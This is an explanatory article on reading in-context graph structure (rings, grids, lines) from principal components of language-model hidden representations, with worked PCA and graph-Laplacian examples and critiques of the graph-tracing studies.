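# Reading in-context task structure from the principal components of token representations in language models

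## Hidden representations, principal components and the graph tracing task

A large language model learns the ordinary meanings of words during training, but it can also pick up new relations between words from its prompt. To study this, researchers give a model a long list of word pairs. The words in each pair are neighbours in an arrangement that the list never describes, such as ten words around a ring. The researchers average the vectors that the model computes for each word and plot the averages along their first two principal components, the directions in which the averages differ most. The words often appear in their order around the ring. The best-known version of the experiment is in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025), and researchers have since disagreed about what the plots prove.

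### Tokens, layers and attention heads

A language model works on tokens, which are units of text. Many common words are single tokens, while rarer words are split into several. At every position in a text, the model outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Most current language models compute these probabilities with a transformer, a neural network made of a stack of layers. The transformer first looks up a vector, a fixed list of numbers, for each input token. Each layer then computes an update for every position and adds it to the vector there. The vector at one position after a given layer is the hidden representation of that token. Researchers also call it the residual stream at that layer, because each layer adds to a running total. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

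Park and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta with about eight billion parameters. It has 32 layers, and each of its hidden representations is a vector of 4,096 numbers. A word that occurs 100 times in the input therefore has 3,200 hidden representations, one for each occurrence after each layer. Before the first layer, the 100 vectors for that word are identical.

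They come to differ because of attention heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 of these in each layer. A head assigns a weight to the current position and to every earlier one. It multiplies the vectors at those positions by matrices fixed in training, takes the weighted average and adds the result to the vector at the current position. In the notation of the ICLR blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a head that puts all its weight on the preceding position adds W_O W_V h_(t−1), where h_(t−1) is the preceding token's vector and W_O and W_V are the head's matrices. Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. So the vector for *apple* can depend on other words in the text only through attention, which in models of this type covers only earlier words.

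A language model's parameters are set in training and do not change when the model is used, so anything it learns from a particular text must be held in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing that text. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, define in-context learning as the ability to use information in a prompt or sequence without updating the parameters. A correct prediction may rest on associations in the weights, on the current text or on both, and we cannot tell which from the prediction alone. Kapl and colleagues separated the two sources with an image-classification task. They tested learning from context by giving the image classes new labels in every sequence, which made memorised labels useless, and tested memory by leaving the class in question out of the context. Graph tracing isolates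 learning from context in a similar way, by arranging familiar words in a pattern that is very unlikely to have appeared in the training text.

### Principal component analysis

Vectors with 4,096 dimensions can't be plotted directly. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds a view in fewer dimensions that keeps as much of the variation among a set of vectors as possible. It first centres the vectors by subtracting their mean from each one. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction along which the centred vectors have the greatest variance. PC2 is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to PC1, and so on. Projecting a vector onto a component gives its coordinate along that direction.

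Four invented vectors with two numbers each are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Word | Vector | After centring | Coordinate on PC1 | Coordinate on PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun | (7, 5) | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 0 |
| milk | (3, 1) | (−2, −2) | −2.83 | 0 |
| rock | (6, 2) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1.41 |
| code | (4, 4) | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1.41 |

The mean of the four vectors is (5, 3). The centred values have a variance of (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5 along each of the original axes and 4 along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. No other direction has a higher variance, so the diagonal is PC1. PC2 must be perpendicular to PC1, which in two dimensions leaves only (1, −1)/√2, where the variance is 1. PC1 therefore accounts for 80% of the total variance. The coordinate of *sun* on PC1 is the dot product of its centred vector with the diagonal, (2 + 2)/√2 = 2.83.

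The procedure is the same with thousands of dimensions. The components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the centred vectors (directions that the matrix stretches without turning), in order of decreasing variance. In their proofs, Park and colleagues instead use "principal component" for the list of coordinates along such a direction, one per word, scaled to length one. PC1 of the example is then (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0). Both usages give the same plot, apart from the scale of each axis.

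PCA's only input is the vectors, so the graph linking the words can affect the plot only through them. The sign of each direction is arbitrary, so the same ring may run clockwise in one plot and anticlockwise in another. Different vectors can also appear in the same place. On PC1 alone, *rock* and *code* are both at zero, although their original vectors are 2.83 apart. Ten centred vectors can vary along up to nine directions, so a plot of two components can leave out up to seven. Park and colleagues warn that low-dimensional views of high-dimensional data can mislead.

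### Words on a ring, a grid and a lattice

In mathematics, a graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. Park and colleagues built graphs whose nodes are words, and tested whether a model could continue a sequence that follows the edges. They chose common words that are one token each, so that every occurrence has a single vector per layer. Most of the words, such as *apple*, *sand*, *math*, *opera* and *phone*, have no obvious relation to one another. They placed the words at random on a ring of ten nodes, a four-by-four square grid, and a hexagonal lattice of 30 nodes that resembles a honeycomb. Each word has two neighbours on the ring, while on the square grid its neighbours are the words directly beside, above and below it.

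The ring in their main illustration is a partial exception to the choice of unrelated words, since all ten of its words are fruits and vegetables, including *apple*, *fig*, *carrot* and *onion*. But the words' meanings don't determine their order around the ring. Ten words can be arranged in a ring in 181,440 ways, even counting rotations and mirror images as the same.

For the grids, the input is a random walk that moves from the current word to any of its neighbours with equal probability. The model receives the words in the order visited, such as *apple bird milk sand sun*, for up to 1,400 tokens. For the ring, Park and colleagues instead sampled neighbouring pairs at random, such as *apple* with *banana*, then *orange* with *onion*, then *fig* with *carrot*. Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours on the graph, but in a list of pairs this is guaranteed only within each pair,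 because the next pair may start anywhere on the ring.

A long walk on a grid also visits each word in proportion to its number of neighbours. In 1,400 tokens, each of the four inner words of the square grid occurs about 117 times and each corner word about 58 times. Random pairs from a ring include every word equally often on average, because each word belongs to two of the possible pairs.

The input never describes the graph. Park and colleagues score the output by rule-following accuracy, the total probability that the model assigns to valid neighbours of the current word. If *car* lies between *apple* and *bird*, and after *car* the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to *apple* and 0.3 to *bird*, the accuracy at that step is 0.8. A model that spread its probability evenly over the ten words of a ring would score 0.2.

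The score measures only the model's output. The larger question is whether the model's hidden representations of the words come to follow the context instead of their usual meanings. Training on ordinary text gives a model vectors that reflect ordinary meanings, so *apple* tends to lie near *orange*, but the two words are far apart on the ring. Park and colleagues motivate the question with the example of a new product named *strawberry*. A model that has just processed the announcement should ideally represent the word as a product and no longer as a fruit. They draw on conceptual role semantics, a philosophical theory on which the meaning of an expression lies in the role it plays among other expressions. Graph tracing reduces that role to only a word's set of neighbours, which has the advantage that the experimenter knows it exactly.

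Rings and grids do appear in the projections, as the same group had already reported in a workshop paper, *Structured In-Context Task Representations* (2024). Researchers disagree about what they mean. The ICLR blog post treats them as a by-product of copying by attention heads, while Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) that models copy in this way and genuinely infer the structure at the same time.

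Other researchers have varied the design. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, used square grids and lines of 16 and 25 words. They presented the grids as walks and the lines as random pairs of adjacent words. They reshuffled the words over the nodes many times so that the results would not depend on any one placement, and they tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) adds a triangular grid and a torus, a grid whose opposite edges join so no word is on a border. Its walks are short, between 48 and 80 words, and the model has to predict a word two steps away, because it could name a word one step away, as in the original task, just by copying a neighbour from earlier in the walk.

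### The human precedent

Park and colleagues point to earlier experiments that gave people a similar task with pictures in place of words. Garvert, Dolan and Behrens (2017), in *A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex*, assigned twelve pictures of objects to the nodes of a graph and showed 23 people random walks on it, with at least three other objects between any two appearances of the same one. The participants did not know about the graph. They pressed a button to indicate whether each object appeared in its normal or mirrored orientation, for 12 blocks of 133 pictures. The next day they saw seven of the objects again in a scanner, in random order.

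The analysis relied on adaptation, in which a brain region responds less strongly to a stimulus that follows one it represents similarly. In the entorhinal cortex, which is also involved in spatial navigation, the response to an object grew with the number of links between it and the previous object, although no participant reported noticing any structure. Garvert and colleagues computed a two-dimensional map from the average response to each pair of objects, and distances on that map correlated with link distances on the graph (r = 0.65).

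Communicability, which counts all the paths between two nodes and gives longer paths less weight, described the data better than the flat map did. It still predicted the brain response in the left hippocampal formation after the researchers had accounted for straight-line distance. In a separate group of 26 people, reaction times also followed communicability, and neither straight-line distance nor the number of links explained them. A recognisable two-dimensional plot can therefore come from data with a different underlying geometry.

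Park and colleagues describe the human results as very similar to their own, but the timing of the measurements limits the similarity. Garvert and colleagues recorded responses a day after the walk, to objects in random order, so their signal had to come from memory of the earlier sequences. Park and colleagues take their vectors from the walk itself, where each word has just followed one of its graph neighbours. A word's vector may therefore carry a trace of that neighbour even if the model represents nothing about the graph as a whole.

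Baram, Nili and colleagues (2026), in *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex*, trained people on two graphs with the same structure but with the same objects in different places. In a second scanning session, at least a day after the first, they found a signal in the medial prefrontal cortex that tracked positions in the structure regardless of which object occupied them. This signal is more abstract than anything measured in graph tracing, where the plots show the positions of particular words.

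### Probes and interventions

Researchers can read and overwrite every activation in a language model. A linear probe is a linear function that they fit to predict some property, such as a word's row in the grid, from hidden representations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene on the computation and observe the output. Ablation switches off a component, for instance by setting an attention head's output to zero. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. Steering adds a chosen vector to a hidden representation while the model is running. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert with respect to a context if one can decode it from the activations but it plays no causal part in the model's response to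 that context.

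## From activations to an ordering, step by step

To turn a model's activations into a picture of n words, Park and colleagues go through these steps:

1. Choose a layer, such as layer 26 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.
2. Run the model on a batch of n prompts about the same graph, each starting from a different word.
3. Pick a context length and collect the hidden representations at the last 50 positions up to that point.
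4. Group these vectors by word and average each group, which gives the class mean of each word.
5. Stack the n class means as the rows of a matrix. For ten words it has 10 rows and 4,096 columns.
6. Centre the rows.
7. Find the principal components of the centred rows.
8. Project every row onto two components, normally PC1 and PC2, and plot the n points.

Step 7 gives the same coordinates with a much smaller matrix than the covariance matrix, which has 4,096 rows and columns if each vector has 4,096 numbers. For ten words, multiplying the centred matrix by its transpose gives a 10 × 10 matrix of dot products between the words' centred means. Each eigenvector of this matrix has one number per word. Multiplying the first eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the words' coordinates on PC1, and doing the same with the second gives their coordinates on PC2.

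### Layer, window and batch

The choice of layer limits how much the context can have changed a vector, because each layer can add more information from the text. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) compared all the layers of their models and chose one about three quarters of the way through, because the results barely changed across a broad range of late layers.

The short window keeps the average from mixing early and late vectors. Attention uses only the current and earlier positions, so the vector at position 300 is the same whether the text stops there or continues to position 1,400. One run of the model therefore supplies the vectors for every context length, but the early vectors are computed from text that covers little of the graph. The drawback of a short window is that it leaves few vectors per word. In 50 steps of a walk on the four-by-four grid, an inner word occurs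 about four times and a corner word about twice, so a corner word can easily be missing.

The batch makes up for the small numbers. Sixteen prompts provide 800 positions, about 33 of them for each corner word. Park and colleagues say that the different starting words ensure that every word occurs at least once. Strictly, that guarantee lasts only while the start of each prompt is still inside the window, and afterwards the number of positions makes a missing word very unlikely. When the context is shorter than 50 tokens, they use all of it. (Their appendix has this condition the wrong way round, with "longer" in place of "smaller", which would leave the window with no purpose.)

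Other researchers average over different sets of tokens. In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, the averages cover the final 200 positions of a 1,400-token walk, so an inner word contributes about 17 vectors and a corner word about eight. Lepori and colleagues use 50 tokens for grids and 50 pairs (100 words) for lines. In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, jackransome objects that a fixed window gives each word a different number of vectors and needs dummy positions for words that have not yet appeared. jackransome's replication instead averages the last four occurrences of each word and leaves out unseen words, which made the plots more stable.

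Using equal counts also has drawbacks. The last four occurrences of a corner word go back about 96 tokens on average, compared with 48 for an inner word, so the class means come from stretches of different lengths. Four occurrences are also too few to balance the preceding words. If each occurrence of an inner word followed one of its four neighbours at random, all four would appear only about 9% of the time.

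One must also choose the token position at which to read the vector. Graph tracing uses the word's own position. David and Fomin instead used prompts that stated an order and then asked a question or made a remark mentioning one of the words. They took the vector at the last token and averaged over many such sentences to get one vector per word. Their points describe the model's state just before it answers, so they aren't directly comparable with points from a random walk.

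### What centring and averaging remove

Hidden representations in one layer usually share a large common component. David and Fomin call centring (subtracting the mean) essential because the ordering becomes visible only after this component is removed. But centring also removes anything else the words have in common. On the ring of fruits and vegetables, anything the vectors share because the words name foods is part of the mean, so the plot can't show whether the model still represents them as foods.

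Averaging the vectors for each word removes the differences between its occurrences. The total variance of the individual vectors is the variance of the class means (weighting each word by its frequency) plus the average variance around those means. PCA of the class means uses only the first term, so a plot of ten means can look the same whether the individual vectors form tight clusters or wide, overlapping ones.

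The second part is substantial in the one case that the ICLR blog post plots. The plot projects all 200 vectors from the end of a walk on the grid onto the plane that PCA found for the class means. Vectors for the same word form separate clusters depending on the preceding word. The vectors for *math* tend to lie between the centres of *plane* and *math* when the preceding word is *plane*, and between those of *egg* and *math* when it is *egg*. The class mean of *math* is the centre of these clusters, and there may be no individual vector near it.

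For the ring, the model's input is a series of random pairs. The second word in a pair always follows a neighbour, while the first may follow any word. Each class mean averages a word's vectors from both positions, so a plot of the means does not show this difference, although the individual vectors might.

The principal components are specific to one arrangement of words. jackransome repeated the grid experiment ten times in each of three conditions and measured the distance between the planes that PC1 and PC2 span in different runs, on a scale where unrelated planes are about 1.41 apart. The planes were very similar when the same words stayed in the same places, barely aligned when the same words moved to new places, and almost unrelated when the words were new as well. A researcher therefore has to recompute the components for each arrangement and can't expect PC1 to mean the same thing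 in plots of different arrangements.

### Reading a ring

By the ring's symmetry, word k of n in the ideal plot has the coordinates cos(2πk/n) and sin(2πk/n). The words are evenly spaced on a circle, and their angles around the centre give their order. The angle θ runs anticlockwise from the positive PC1 axis. It satisfies tan θ = PC2/PC1, and the signs of the two coordinates determine the quadrant. Most programming languages compute it with the atan2 function.

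The six words below have invented coordinates of the kind that a noisy ring might produce.

| Word | PC1 | PC2 | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| box | −4 | 3 | 143° |
| egg | −1 | −5 | 259° |
| math | 3 | −2 | 326° |
| opera | 5 | 1 | 11° |
| phone | −4 | −1 | 194° |
| sand | 1 | 4 | 76° |

Sorting by angle gives *opera, sand, box, phone, egg, math* and then *opera* again. The gaps between neighboring words range from 45° to 68°, whereas in an ideal ring each would be 60°. Suppose the experimenter had written the true ring as *box, sand, opera, math, egg, phone*. This is the same ring, listed from a different starting word and in the opposite direction.

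The starting word and the direction of reading are arbitrary, because a ring has no first word and the plot may be a mirror image. Rotation is arbitrary too, because an ideal ring has equal variance in every direction of its plane, so small irregularities determine where PC1 points. With six possible starting words and two directions, 12 lists describe the same six-word ring, so it is easier to compare neighbour pairs than lists. The recovered ring has the pairs *opera–sand, sand–box, box–phone, phone–egg, egg–math* and *math–opera*, all of which are also in the true ring.

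If noise had swapped *math* and *opera*, four of the six pairs would still be correct. A random ring of six words has 2.4 correct pairs on average, so four is less impressive than it sounds. The chance that a random ring is completely correct is 1 in 60.

Unequal scales on the two axes do little harm, because stretching one axis changes the angles but not the cyclic order of the words. A word close to the centre is more of a problem, since a small error in its coordinates can change its angle a lot.

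### Lines, grids and tori

Sorting by angle gives a cyclic order for any set of points, even random ones, so a cyclic order is not evidence that the words form a ring. A line is especially easy to mistake for a ring because its points ideally form an arch. PC1 rises or falls steadily from one end of the line to the other, while PC2 is high at both ends and low in the middle (or the reverse). The ideal coordinates for six words, before any scaling of the axes, are as follows.

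| Place on the line | PC1 | PC2 | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 42° |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0 | 0° |
| 3 | 0.26 | −0.87 | 287° |
| 4 | −0.26 | −0.87 | 253° |
| 5 | −0.71 | 0 | 180° |
| 6 | −0.97 | 0.87 | 138° |

Sorting the words by angle gives the order 2, 1, 6, 5, 4, 3, which is correct except that it joins the two ends of the line, words 1 and 6. These words are 1.93 apart, about twice the longest step between true neighbours (0.98). On a ring, that step would be as short as the others. For a line, PC1 alone gives the correct order, but it doesn't determine which end comes first.

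David and Fomin make the comparison without a plot, by computing the distances between all pairs of words in the full space and rank-correlating them with the distances that a given shape would produce. For a ring of N words, the expected distance between places i and j is the smaller of |i − j| and N − |i − j|, so the first and last words are one step apart, rather than N − 1 as on a line. When they described an order as an open line, the ring opened only partly, by an amount that depended on the model. A nearly closed curve may therefore come from an arrangement that has two ends.

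A square grid can be read directly from the plane. Ideally, the plot shows four rows and four columns, and lines drawn between known neighbours show whether the grid is intact or folded. The rows may run diagonally across the plot because the two directions of a square grid have equal variance. Rotating the grid by quarter turns or reflecting it keeps the same neighbours, so there are eight equivalent ways to write down the layout.

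A torus needs four components, because each word has a position on two separate cycles, one along the rows and one along the columns, and each cycle needs a cosine and a sine. If PC1 and PC2 captured only one cycle of a four-by-four torus, the 16 words would fall on four points, with four words on each. If the cycles are equally long, all four components have equal variance, and PCA may also return mixtures of the two cycles. The reader then has to look for a rotation in four dimensions that separates them. jackransome found a milder case among several new graphs, where one looked like a three-dimensional shape that the plot had flattened into two dimensions.

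Points that are close together in the plot are not always linked. When David and Fomin described a binary tree in words, the vectors were arranged by depth. Words at the same level were close together, while parents and their own children were the farthest pairs. Joining the nearest points would have recovered the tree's levels but missed its links.

### What the plots show in Llama-3.1-8B

For the ring of fruits and vegetables, Park and colleagues found that the arrangement of the tokens changes from layer to layer. *Apple* and *orange* are close together at layer 6 but almost opposite around layer 26, which matches their places on the ring, and the separation is clearer with longer contexts. Park and colleagues conclude that the early layers still reflect what the model learned in training and that deeper layers override it. The change in the leading plane is consistent with that conclusion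 but can't establish it, because the two vectors may remain similar in directions outside the plane or in the part that centring removed.

The grid and the hexagonal lattice also become clear in the deeper layers. Words in the middle of the grid are more widely spaced than those at the edges. Park and colleagues attribute this to the walk visiting the inner words more often, and infer that the vectors reflect frequency as well as structure. PCA counts each class mean once, so frequency can have this effect only by changing the class means.

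The distortion could also come from the geometry of the ideal plot. For a four-by-four grid, the coordinates of the four columns are proportional to 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, so the middle gap (0.77) is about 40% wider than the outer gaps (0.54) without any effect of frequency. The rows are spaced the same way. Visit frequency may add to the distortion in Llama, but the shape alone doesn't show that it does. An input in which every word occurred equally often would separate the two explanations.

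Others have replicated the basic result. The ICLR blog post reproduces the grid at layer 26 after 1,400 tokens, and jackransome recovered it from walks of 900 tokens. Kowalyshyn and colleagues obtained a ring of 16 words at layer 26, using random walks instead of random pairs.

### Other models and other layers

Park and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more models: a smaller Llama, the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions, and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They plotted each model's last layer for the grid and the hexagonal lattice, but chose a different layer in each model for the ring.

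| Model | Number of layers | Layer shown for the ring | Components shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 14 | PC2 and PC3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 10 | PC1 and PC2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 16 | PC1 and PC2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 20 | PC1 and PC2 |

These layers range from about a third to nearly nine tenths of the way through the model. Even for the original Llama-3.1-8B, Park and colleagues compared the ring with its ideal shape at layer 10, which they describe as an earlier layer in which the ring is observed. The plots show that each model has a ring at some layer, but not that the ring occurs at a predictable depth. Choosing the layer after seeing the plots also makes it easier to find a ring that arose by chance.

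Llama-3.2-1B is the only one of the four models whose ring is not in the first two components. Its PC1 captures some other difference between the words, which Park and colleagues do not identify and which has more variance than either coordinate of the ring. One word with an unusual vector would be enough to produce such a component, and the words' coordinates on PC1 would show whether this had happened. A standard plot of PC1 against PC2 would have shown the ring from the side, with words from opposite halves of the circle at the same height, so anyone who saw only that plot could have concluded that the model had no ring.

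## Why the leading components of a ring form a circle

The ideal coordinates for a ring, a line and a grid all come from the same calculation, which needs only the list of edges. It assigns each word a number, aiming to give neighbouring words similar numbers. An assignment's score, called the Dirichlet energy, is the sum over all edges of the squared difference between the numbers at the two ends.

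### Dirichlet energy and the graph Laplacian

Suppose *sun, milk, rock* and *code* form a ring in that order and have the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 2. The differences along the four edges are 2, 1, 2 and 1, so the energy is 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 10.

The graph Laplacian gives the same answer. It is the degree matrix (each word's number of neighbours, on the diagonal) minus the adjacency matrix (1 for every pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere).

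| | sun | milk | rock | code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| milk | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| rock | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| code | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Multiplying this matrix L by the list x = (1, 3, 4, 2) gives (−3, 1, 3, −1). Each entry is the sum of the differences between a word's value and its neighbours' values. For *sun*, this is (1 − 3) + (1 − 2) = −3. The dot product of x and Lx is −3 + 3 + 12 − 2 = 10, the same as the energy found earlier.

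The energy equals xᵀLx on any graph, because an edge between words i and j contributes x_i(x_i − x_j) through the row of i and x_j(x_j − x_i) through the row of j, which add up to (x_i − x_j)². Park and colleagues count every edge twice in their definition and once in their proof, but doubling the energy doesn't change which assignment minimizes it.

Hidden representations have thousands of numbers per word instead of one. Their energy is the sum of the energies in each dimension, which equals the sum of squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words. Halving every vector divides this energy by four, so Lepori and colleagues correct for scale by dividing it by the sum of squared distances over all pairs of words.

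The energy is zero only if every two words joined by an edge have the same value. In a connected graph, a path of edges links any two words, so zero energy requires all the words to have the same value, as the MMiDS Textbook's *Spectral properties of the Laplacian matrix* explains. Such an assignment has the lowest possible energy but contains no information about the graph.

Park and colleagues exclude useless solutions by defining a series of energy minimisers, z(1), z(2) and so on. Each has the least energy of all lists that have length one and are perpendicular to the earlier minimisers. The fixed length prevents the numbers from shrinking to zero. The constant list is z(1), so every later list must sum to zero. z(3) can't repeat z(2) because the two must be perpendicular.

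These minimisers are the eigenvectors of L in order of increasing eigenvalue. If Lz = λz and z has length one, then zᵀLz = λ, so each pattern's eigenvalue is its energy. The spectral embedding of the graph places word i at the coordinates z(2)_i and z(3)_i. Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania state the classical result that, for a connected graph, this drawing has the lowest possible energy among those with centred, perpendicular coordinate vectors of length one. In *Drawing Graphs by Eigenvectors*, Koren (2005) lists these optimal layouts and speed among the method's main advantages.

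### The eigenvectors of a ring

On a ring of n words, each word has two neighbours, so the eigenvector equation at word j is

2v_j − v_(j−1) − v_(j+1) = λv_j.

A wave that goes through k full cycles around the ring, v_j = cos(2πkj/n), solves the equation. By the addition formulas for cosines, the values on either side of v_j add up to 2cos(2πk/n) times v_j. The left side is therefore (2 − 2cos(2πk/n))v_j, so λ = 2 − 2cos(2πk/n). The sine wave sin(2πkj/n) works in the same way and has the same eigenvalue. Rajaraman (2012) gives this proof in his lecture notes and verifies that the waves are perpendicular to one another, so every eigenvector is one of these waves or a combination of them.

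For ten words the eigenvalues are as follows.

| Cycles around the ring (k) | Eigenvalue | Independent patterns | Phase step between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 (constant) | 0° |
| 1 | 0.382 | 2 (sine and cosine) | 36° |
| 2 | 1.382 | 2 | 72° |
| 3 | 2.618 | 2 | 108° |
| 4 | 3.618 | 2 | 144° |
| 5 | 4 | 1 (alternating signs) | 180° |

The two smoothest patterns after the constant one are the cosine and sine with k = 1. Using them as coordinates places word j at angle 2πj/n on a circle, as in the ideal ring plot.

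Lecture slides hosted by NTUA, the National Technical University of Athens, also show this without trigonometric identities, by starting from the circle and using its symmetry. Reflecting the circle across the line from its centre through a word swaps that word's two neighbours, so the midpoint between them lies on this line. With ten words, the midpoint's distance from the centre is cos 36° = 0.809 of the radius. Twice the word's position minus the sum of its neighbours' positions is therefore 2 − 1.618 = 0.382 times the word's position. By rotational symmetry, this factor is the same for every word, so both coordinates satisfy the eigenvector equation.

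The other pairs give worse pictures of the ring. With k = 2, the sequence goes around the circle twice, so words five places apart fall on the same point. With k = 3, neighbours are 108° apart and the edges form a star. A random centred list with norm one has an average energy of 20/9, or 2.22, and each coordinate of the k = 1 circle has about a sixth of that.

The derivation does not use the words' meanings. The Laplacian contains only 2s, −1s and 0s, so replacing *math* with *opera* changes only a label. Unrelated words can therefore form as good a ring as the months of the year if the vectors of neighbouring words are close enough together. The algebra does not explain what brings these vectors together in a language model, but *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* attributes it to attention heads that mix each word's vector with the previous word's.

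### Lines and grids

Removing one edge turns a ring into a line, or path graph. The two end words now have one neighbour each, so the equation at the first word is v_1 − v_2 = λv_1. This is the ring equation with an imaginary word added before the first, where v_0 = v_1. The same holds at the last word, so the waves must level off at both ends. Cosines with a whole number k of half cycles satisfy this condition, giving v_j = cos(πk(j − ½)/n) with eigenvalue 2 − 2cos(πk/n).

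For ten words on a line, the two smallest non-zero eigenvalues are 0.098 and 0.382. Their patterns are half a cycle and a full cycle of a cosine, respectively. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the second coordinate is a quadratic function of the first, so the arch is a parabola. Unlike a ring, the arch has fixed axes (apart from their signs) because its two eigenvalues differ.

Similar curves occur in representations that models learn during training. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. The months form a closed loop, while historical years form an open curve. Plotting the years on any two components gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that oscillates at one frequency horizontally and another vertically.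 The arch is the simplest case, with half a cycle on one axis and a full cycle on the other.

For a square grid, each eigenvector is the product of a line pattern along the rows and a line pattern along the columns, and its eigenvalue is the sum of theirs. A line of four words has eigenvalues 0, 0.586, 2 and 3.414. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the four-by-four grid is therefore 0.586, and it occurs twice, once for a half cycle across the columns and once for a half cycle down the rows. The values of these two patterns at a word identify its column and row. The next eigenvalue, 1.172, belongs to the product of the two half cycles.

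Even a perfect energy minimiser may not look like its graph in the first two components. In an elongated grid with two rows of five words, for example, the half cycle along the rows has an eigenvalue of 0.382, the full cycle has 1.382, and the pattern that separates the two rows has 2. The two-dimensional spectral embedding is therefore an arch of five points with two words on each, and only the third component separates the rows.

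Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, argue that the relevant graph is the grid with weighted edges. In their model of attention, a word's vector draws more on neighbours that occur often, so an edge between two common words has more weight than an edge at a corner. They give this as the underlying reason why Llama's grid looks compressed at its boundary.

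Applied to the four-by-four grid, the averaging rule moves the corner words inwards, which could explain a rounded outline. But it also narrows the gap between the two middle columns relative to the outer gaps, from 1.41 times as wide in the plain spectral embedding to 1.28 times in the outer rows and 1.36 times in the inner rows. The rule therefore can't explain a centre that is wider than in the plain spectral embedding.

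### From low energy to principal components

Park and colleagues give a theorem that connects principal components, which are computed from vectors alone, to the spectral embedding of a graph. In its informal version, if a matrix of representations minimises the Dirichlet energy and is not degenerate, its first two principal components are z(2) and z(3). That version also assumes at least as many words as dimensions, which would exclude ten words with 4,096 dimensions each, but the formal version drops this condition.

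The formal theorem is about a matrix H with one row per word. Any such matrix is a sum of simple patterns, known as its singular value decomposition. Each pattern consists of a list u_k with one number per word, a direction in the space of activations, and a strength σ_k, called a singular value. The lists are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the directions. The theorem assumes that H has the lowest energy of all matrices whose first s singular values are at least ε_1, ε_2, …, ε_s, where ε_1 > ε_2 > … > ε_s > 0.

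The proof begins by splitting up the energy. Since the directions are perpendicular, the energy of H is the sum of σ_k² times the energy of u_k. Making a pattern weaker can never raise this sum, so every singular value falls to its lower bound, and any without a bound falls to zero. (The constant pattern has no energy at any strength, but centring will remove it anyway.)

A result that Ky Fan published in 1949 implies that no set of s perpendicular lists of length one has a lower total energy than the first s eigenvectors of the Laplacian. Because the bounds are unequal, the energy is lowest when the lists are these eigenvectors and the smoothest ones get the greatest strengths. For the line of ten words with bounds 3, 2 and 1, the lowest-energy choice gives strength 3 to the constant list, 2 to the half cycle and 1 to the full cycle, with an energy of 9 × 0 + 4 × 0.098 + 1 × 0.382 = 0.77.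 Exchanging the last two strengths would raise the energy to 1.63.

PCA now centres the rows of H, which removes the constant list and leaves all the others unchanged, because they already sum to zero. The strongest remaining pattern is z(2), so it becomes PC1, and z(3) becomes PC2. Centring uses up one pattern, so s bounds yield s − 1 components with any variance, and a two-dimensional plot needs at least three bounds. (The proof claims s components, one too many.)

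### What the theorem assumes

The circle depends heavily on the bounds. Without them, the energy is lowest when all the words have the same vector, and there is nothing to plot. If the bounds covered only the constant pattern and one other, all the centred vectors would lie on a single line. The plot of a ring would then show the circle from the side, even though neighbours would be close together and the energy low. A model that made neighbouring words similar would produce a ring only if something also kept the vectors spread out in a second direction. The theorem assumes this spread but does not explain why a transformer would maintain it.

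Real representations are also not minimisers in the theorem's sense. With three bounds, the minimiser's centred vectors lie exactly in a plane, whereas the class means of ten words in Llama can vary in nine directions. Yang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original paper, say that falling energy is "not the fundamental cause" of the geometry. They argue that the minimisation hypothesis doesn't explain why a model would minimise energy, or why the energy stays above zero when zero-energy solutions are so easy to find.

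They also measured each pattern's energy across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, after scaling the representations to the same total size at every layer. The overall energy fell, but the energy in the first two patterns rose. We would expect this if the rough patterns faded and left the smooth ones with a larger share of the variance, but not if the process simply reduced energy wherever it could.

Even when the energy is not exactly minimised, it limits how much variance can lie outside the plane of the two smoothest patterns. For a ring of ten words, the energy divided by the total squared length of the centred vectors is at least 0.382. Each unit of variance outside the plane contributes at least 1.382 to the energy, exactly 1 more than this minimum. If the ratio is 0.6, then at most 0.6 − 0.382, or about 22%, of the variance lies outside the plane. The ratio doesn't determine how the rest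 is divided between the plane's two directions, so the ring could still be flattened.

The converse of the theorem also fails, since Karkada and colleagues derive circles without any energy minimisation. In their data, how often two months occur near each other depends only on the interval between them. A matrix whose entries depend only on the distance around a ring always has sines and cosines as its eigenvectors. In graph tracing, the principal components would likewise be exact waves if the dot products between class means depended only on the number of steps between two words.

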